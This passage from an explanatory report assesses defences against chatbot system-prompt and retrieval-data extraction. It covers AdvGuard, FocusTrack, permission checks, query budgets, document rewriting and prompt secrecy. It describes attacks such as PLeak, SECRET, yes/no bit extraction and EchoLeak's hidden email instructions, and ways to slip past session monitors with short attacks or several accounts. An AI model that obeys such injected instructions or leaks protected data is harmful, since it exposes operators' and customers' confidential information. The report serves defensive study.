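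In real traffic, far fewer than one message in ten would be part of an attack. If one message in 1,000 were, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every attack message. Some of those alarms would end a customer's session.

The delay AdvGuard adds is unlikely to matter to an operator, because a chatbot often needs seconds to write an answer. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per message on average, and 99 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%.

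### Comparison with other defences

Nayan and colleagues also ran two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, through AdvGuard against four chatbots with known system prompts. They repeated the attacks against four other defences: a sandwich prompt, which puts protective instructions on both sides of the user's message; a filter that removes copied text from answers; PromptObfuscation; and PromptKeeper. The table gives averages over the four chatbots.

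| Defence | Whole prompt leaked: PLeak | Whole prompt leaked: LeakAgent | ROUGE-L: PLeak | ROUGE-L: LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich prompt | 66.0% | 71.3% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Output filter | 18.0% | 17.5% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AdvGuard | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

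AdvGuard did far better than the sandwich prompt and the output filter, and about as well as PromptObfuscation and PromptKeeper. PromptKeeper leaked the whole prompt less often than AdvGuard in seven of the eight combinations of attack and chatbot, although Nayan and colleagues describe AdvGuard's leakage as consistently lower. The case for AdvGuard is mainly practical, because a developer who rents a commercial model can always inspect the user's messages but can't insert vectors into the model and may not receive token probabilities.

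The table doesn't include usefulness, on which PromptObfuscation and PromptKeeper did badly in other tests. AdvGuard leaves the answers to permitted messages unchanged, so it affects ordinary users only through false alarms and the short delay.

All four chatbots ran on small open models: GPT-2 (from 2019), Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Without a defence, they disclosed the whole prompt in 74% to 98% of cases. A more resistant model might force an attacker to try more varied approaches, which would be harder to link. The two attacks could react to AdvGuard's refusals, but the researchers used them as published, without redesigning them to avoid sending similar messages.

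### Attacks too short to form a pattern

Many successful extractions end long before AdvGuard has 30 linked messages. The follow-up attack that worked on GPT-4 in 2024 took two messages, and Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns for closed commercial models. At least 272 of the 300 successes in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* took only one turn.

AdvGuard has only its message filter against such attacks, and tests of that filter gave conflicting results. It detected between 95% and 99.7% of attack messages in one set of tests, which used handwritten and generated extraction requests, but only 69% in the test of AdvGuard's parts. Nayan and colleagues don't explain the gap. Recall, the share of attack messages detected, doesn't depend on the harmless conversations, so the attack messages in the second test were probably harder to recognise.

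If the filter catches each message independently with a probability of 95%, an attacker who sends five messages has a 23% chance of getting at least one through. That chance rises to 84% if the filter's probability of catching each message is 69%.

Lowering the required number of linked messages would let AdvGuard act sooner, but less reliably. The researchers measured this trade-off in a representative case.

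| Linked messages required | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 62% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 72% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 98% | 0% |

A minimum of 20 messages would have been almost as accurate as 30, and the chatbot would have answered ten fewer messages before the first check.

Even in the tests with 100% recall, AdvGuard also can't have stopped every attack message in time. A message joins the graph only after it passes the message filter, so the chatbot answers about 30 linked messages before the classifier can act. If the filter blocks 69%, the attacker gets 30 messages through after roughly 97 attempts. The researchers presumably count the earlier messages as detected once the classifier flags their group. The low leakage in the live tests suggests that the message filter prevented most of the leaks there, or that the messages it missed were ineffective.

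AdvGuard's threat model leaves out attackers who use several accounts. Ten accounts could send 29 linked messages each, 290 in total, without any group reaching 30. AdvGuard also clears its graph at intervals, for example every 24 hours, so a slow attacker's earlier messages stop counting. Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting or varying the questions makes an attack less efficient, but did not test by how much.

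The method should work better against attacks on retrieval stores, because they need hundreds of questions. SECRET, the attack that recovered up to half of a 1,000-record store, repeats the same request in every message, so many of its messages should be similar. IKEA's ordinary-looking questions on varied subjects would be harder to link. Nobody has reported testing AdvGuard on either attack.

A monitor also needs to check for the right signs. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that two existing detectors, one for unsafe content and one for unnatural text, flagged none of SECRET's attacks even when given the full history of its messages and the chatbot's answers. They missed the attacks because the requests were polite and fluent and the answers contained nothing that a general safety filter would classify as dangerous.

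### A simulated attack on a company assistant

Balashov and colleagues used a detector that checks answers as well as questions. They simulated an assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from a company's documents and emails. The system prompt included an instruction not to disclose confidential material, and a classifier screened messages for known prompt injections. An attacker still reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns.

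That is more than 22 correct words per turn, so the assistant must have revealed whole phrases or sentences. In another case, the attacker asked only yes/no questions and recovered a secret key of *n* bits with about *n* questions, in over 99% of attempts. This matches the theoretical minimum when each answer reveals one bit, but the assistant has to truthfully answer almost every question about a secret it should protect.

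The detector, FocusTrack, uses signs of a gradual attack such as unusual wording, successive questions on the same narrow subject, repeated refusals, and answers that quote internal documents the user didn't ask about. In test conversations created by the researchers, FocusTrack detected 90% of attacks when it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, and 75% when it wrongly flagged 5%. A simpler detector based mainly on keywords detected 60% and 40% at the same false-alarm rates.

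When the detector flagged a possible attack, the application could cut off the assistant's access to internal data for the rest of the conversation. Balashov and colleagues reported that this drastically reduced successful attacks but sometimes interrupted legitimate work. They also tried using a second model to detect confidential text in the answers. It caught 88% of the leaked tokens, and at that rate it would miss about 60 words of a leaked 500-word report.

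The paper's introduction gives FocusTrack's detection rate as 96% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the results table gives 75%. Many of its citations point to unrelated works. The paper doesn't name the model behind the simulated assistant or define the 90% accuracy. The simulation shows how a gradual attack could work, but it is poor evidence of how often one would succeed against a real company.

Other session monitors have different targets. Nayan and colleagues mention LeakSealer, which looks for unusual topics in past conversations, and G-Guard and TRACE, which detect harmful requests that develop over several turns. Akamai announced a detector, described by Meiri (2026) in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, that is meant to identify users who probe an assistant's tools, permissions and limits. The announcement contains no detection rates.

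### Permission checks before retrieval

A permission check depends only on who the user is, whereas a monitor has to infer what the user is trying to do. Before searching, the application excludes any documents the user isn't allowed to read. If the pharmacy excludes its 300 staff notes from customers' searches, the chatbot's answers to customers don't depend on the notes and reveal no information about them, however many questions customers ask.

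This protection works only if the check happens outside the model. If the application retrieves a staff note and tells the model not to show it to customers, an attacker only has to get the model to disobey. SecureFlag therefore advises developers to enforce access rules in separate systems that they can audit, and to give each task only the access it needs.

Balashov and colleagues recommend permission checks too, but did not measure the checks' effect. They tested a stricter version, in which the assistant received only harmless details about a document, such as its length and general subject. This prevented detailed leaks, but the assistant could no longer answer questions about the document's contents.

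Permission checks don't prevent a user from drawing conclusions from permitted documents. The pharmacy might reasonably show customers all three passages that revealed the insulin shortage. To prevent the inference, it would have to recognise in advance that the passages are sensitive together.

A permission check can also work as designed and still let data out. In the EchoLeak attack, which Balashov and colleagues recreated, an outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee's assistant reads the email and collects confidential text from files the employee is allowed to open. The check passes because the request comes from the employee's account.

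For some chatbots, every user has the same permissions. If those permissions allow searching all the uploaded files, a permission check can't block any of them, and the only reliable protection is not to upload confidential files. *External Data Extraction Attacks* reports that a project called GPTs-Filtor found leaks of uploaded files in 618 of 1,331 customised versions of ChatGPT. The leaks exposed 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records.

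### Query budgets

A query budget limits how many questions a user can ask in a given period. SecureFlag recommends such limits because they slow repeated probing and give the operator time to notice it. If the pharmacy allows 50 questions a day and each retrieves four passages, one customer can see at most 200 of the store's 2,000 passages a day and would need at least ten days to copy them all.

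None of the studies tested a question budget directly, but their coverage curves allow a rough estimate of its effect. With a limit of 100 questions instead of 300, SECRET would have recovered about two fifths fewer records from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That reduction is smaller than the two-thirds cut in questions because the attack finds most of its records early.

Budgets do little to protect small secrets. The pharmacy's refund limit takes ten well-chosen questions to find, and the insulin shortage took three. A budget small enough to protect them would stop many ordinary customers from finishing a conversation. Someone with several accounts also has several budgets, unless the pharmacy can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

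### Changing what the search returns

Attack questions often match the documents they retrieve less closely than ordinary questions do, so a retrieval system can try to block them by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the question. *External Data Extraction Attacks* tested a cut-off strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents. The SECRET attack still recovered 24.6% of the store in its first 100 questions, about a sixth less than the roughly 29% it recovered in the paper's other tests without a defence.

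Adding public documents to the store makes private ones harder to find. The researchers mixed Wikipedia articles into the medical records, from one article for every five records up to equal numbers. As the number of articles grew, SECRET's final coverage of the private records fell from 44.2% to 33.5%, while its early coverage stayed between 21.3% and 23.6%. Once the attack has found one medical record, it can search for similar ones with little interference from the articles, which mainly make it harder to find a new group of records.

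The application can also have another model rewrite the retrieved documents before the chatbot reads them. The table shows the effects of rephrasing and summarising. The last column shows how GPT-5.4 compared answers to normal questions with and without rewriting, so 50% means no difference in quality.

| Treatment of documents | Coverage after 100 questions | Final coverage | Semantic similarity to originals | Rewritten version preferred |
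|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 45.5% | 1.000 | 50% |
| Rephrased | 21.6% | 36.7% | 0.974 | 37% |
| Summarised | 0% | 0% | 0.911 | 20% |

Summaries stopped all copying by the study's definition. The researchers argue that most of the private information still leaked, because similarity to the original documents remained high. That is plausible for rephrased records, but the summaries' similarity score of 0.911 is hard to interpret without the score for two unrelated medical conversations, which the paper doesn't give. A summary could leave out a patient's phone number and still score high because it describes the same illness.

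The loss of quality is clearer. With summaries, the judge preferred the chatbot's new answers in only one comparison in five. For the pharmacy, a summary of a product leaflet might omit the dose the customer asked about.

### Differentially private retrieval

Differential privacy can limit what answers reveal about a document no matter how the user words the questions, but Wu and colleagues needed a total ε above 1,000 to keep 100 separately protected answers reasonably useful. At that level, the bound places no practical limit on leakage.

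Answering from a private synthetic copy of the store avoids this growing problem. For the pharmacy, such a copy would suit general questions, such as which side effects customers often mention, but not a question about one customer's late parcel, because the copy has to obscure details about individuals.

Training a model with differential privacy can protect its training data but not the documents that the application retrieves, although results for private training are sometimes mistaken for evidence about private retrieval. Balashov and colleagues, who acknowledge this limit in their comparison of defences, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on company documents, with and without differential privacy. An attacker who guessed whether a text was in the training data was right 90% of the time without differential privacy, but only about half the time, no better than chance, at ε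 = 3 per document.

### Whether to keep system prompts secret

No tested defence stops every leak, so operators have to decide how much should depend on secrecy. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises them not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The prompt should therefore contain no passwords, database connection details or similar data. SecureFlag extends this advice to all hidden context, including tool descriptions, which should not mention roles or access requirements.

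SecureFlag gives the example of a support chatbot whose system prompt contains the name of the internal customer tier that gets premium service. An attacker who learns the name can claim to belong to that tier. Keeping the name secret would prevent this only until the next leak. A better solution is for the application to look up the customer's tier in its own records, so that a claim in the chat has no effect.

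The pharmacy can treat its refund limit in the same way, by making the refund function reject anything above £40 even if a customer has persuaded the model to ignore the system prompt. If the limit exists only in that prompt, such a customer may get a larger refund.

Some companies publish their prompts, including xAI for Grok and Anthropic for its Claude apps. Publishing a prompt removes most of the reason to extract it and lets outsiders check the rules the chatbot is supposed to follow. WhatsApp's users, for example, learned only through a bug that its support chatbot had instructions not to recommend a regulator. A published prompt may still be incomplete, and readers usually can't verify that the chatbot runs on exactly that text.

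The commercial argument for confidentiality is strongest when the prompt is most of the product, as with many customised chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. A competitor with the prompt can offer the same chatbot within minutes. Secrecy protects such a product only partly, because someone can work out much of what the prompt does from the chatbot's ordinary answers. The pharmacy has less to lose, since a competitor who copied its 400-word prompt would still lack its stock, staff and customer records.

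A disclosed prompt can also help with later attacks. SecureFlag points out that someone who knows the names and parameters of a chatbot's tools has specific targets for prompt injection, even if their description contains no password. Meiri makes a similar argument about questions that seem harmless individually, such as what an assistant can do, which sources it uses and which requests it refuses. Akamai studied more than 170 deployed assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still answer questions like these.

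Akamai sells protection against such probing, and neither Meiri nor SecureFlag measures how much more often an attack succeeds after a leak. The pharmacy example does show how a leak could help an attacker. Even if the refund function enforces the £40 limit, a dishonest customer who knows the limit can submit two claims for £39 instead of one for £78, and no member of staff will see either. Keeping the prompt secret makes this a little harder, but a second rule in the refund function, limiting each customer's total refunds per month, would prevent it even if the customer had read the whole prompt.
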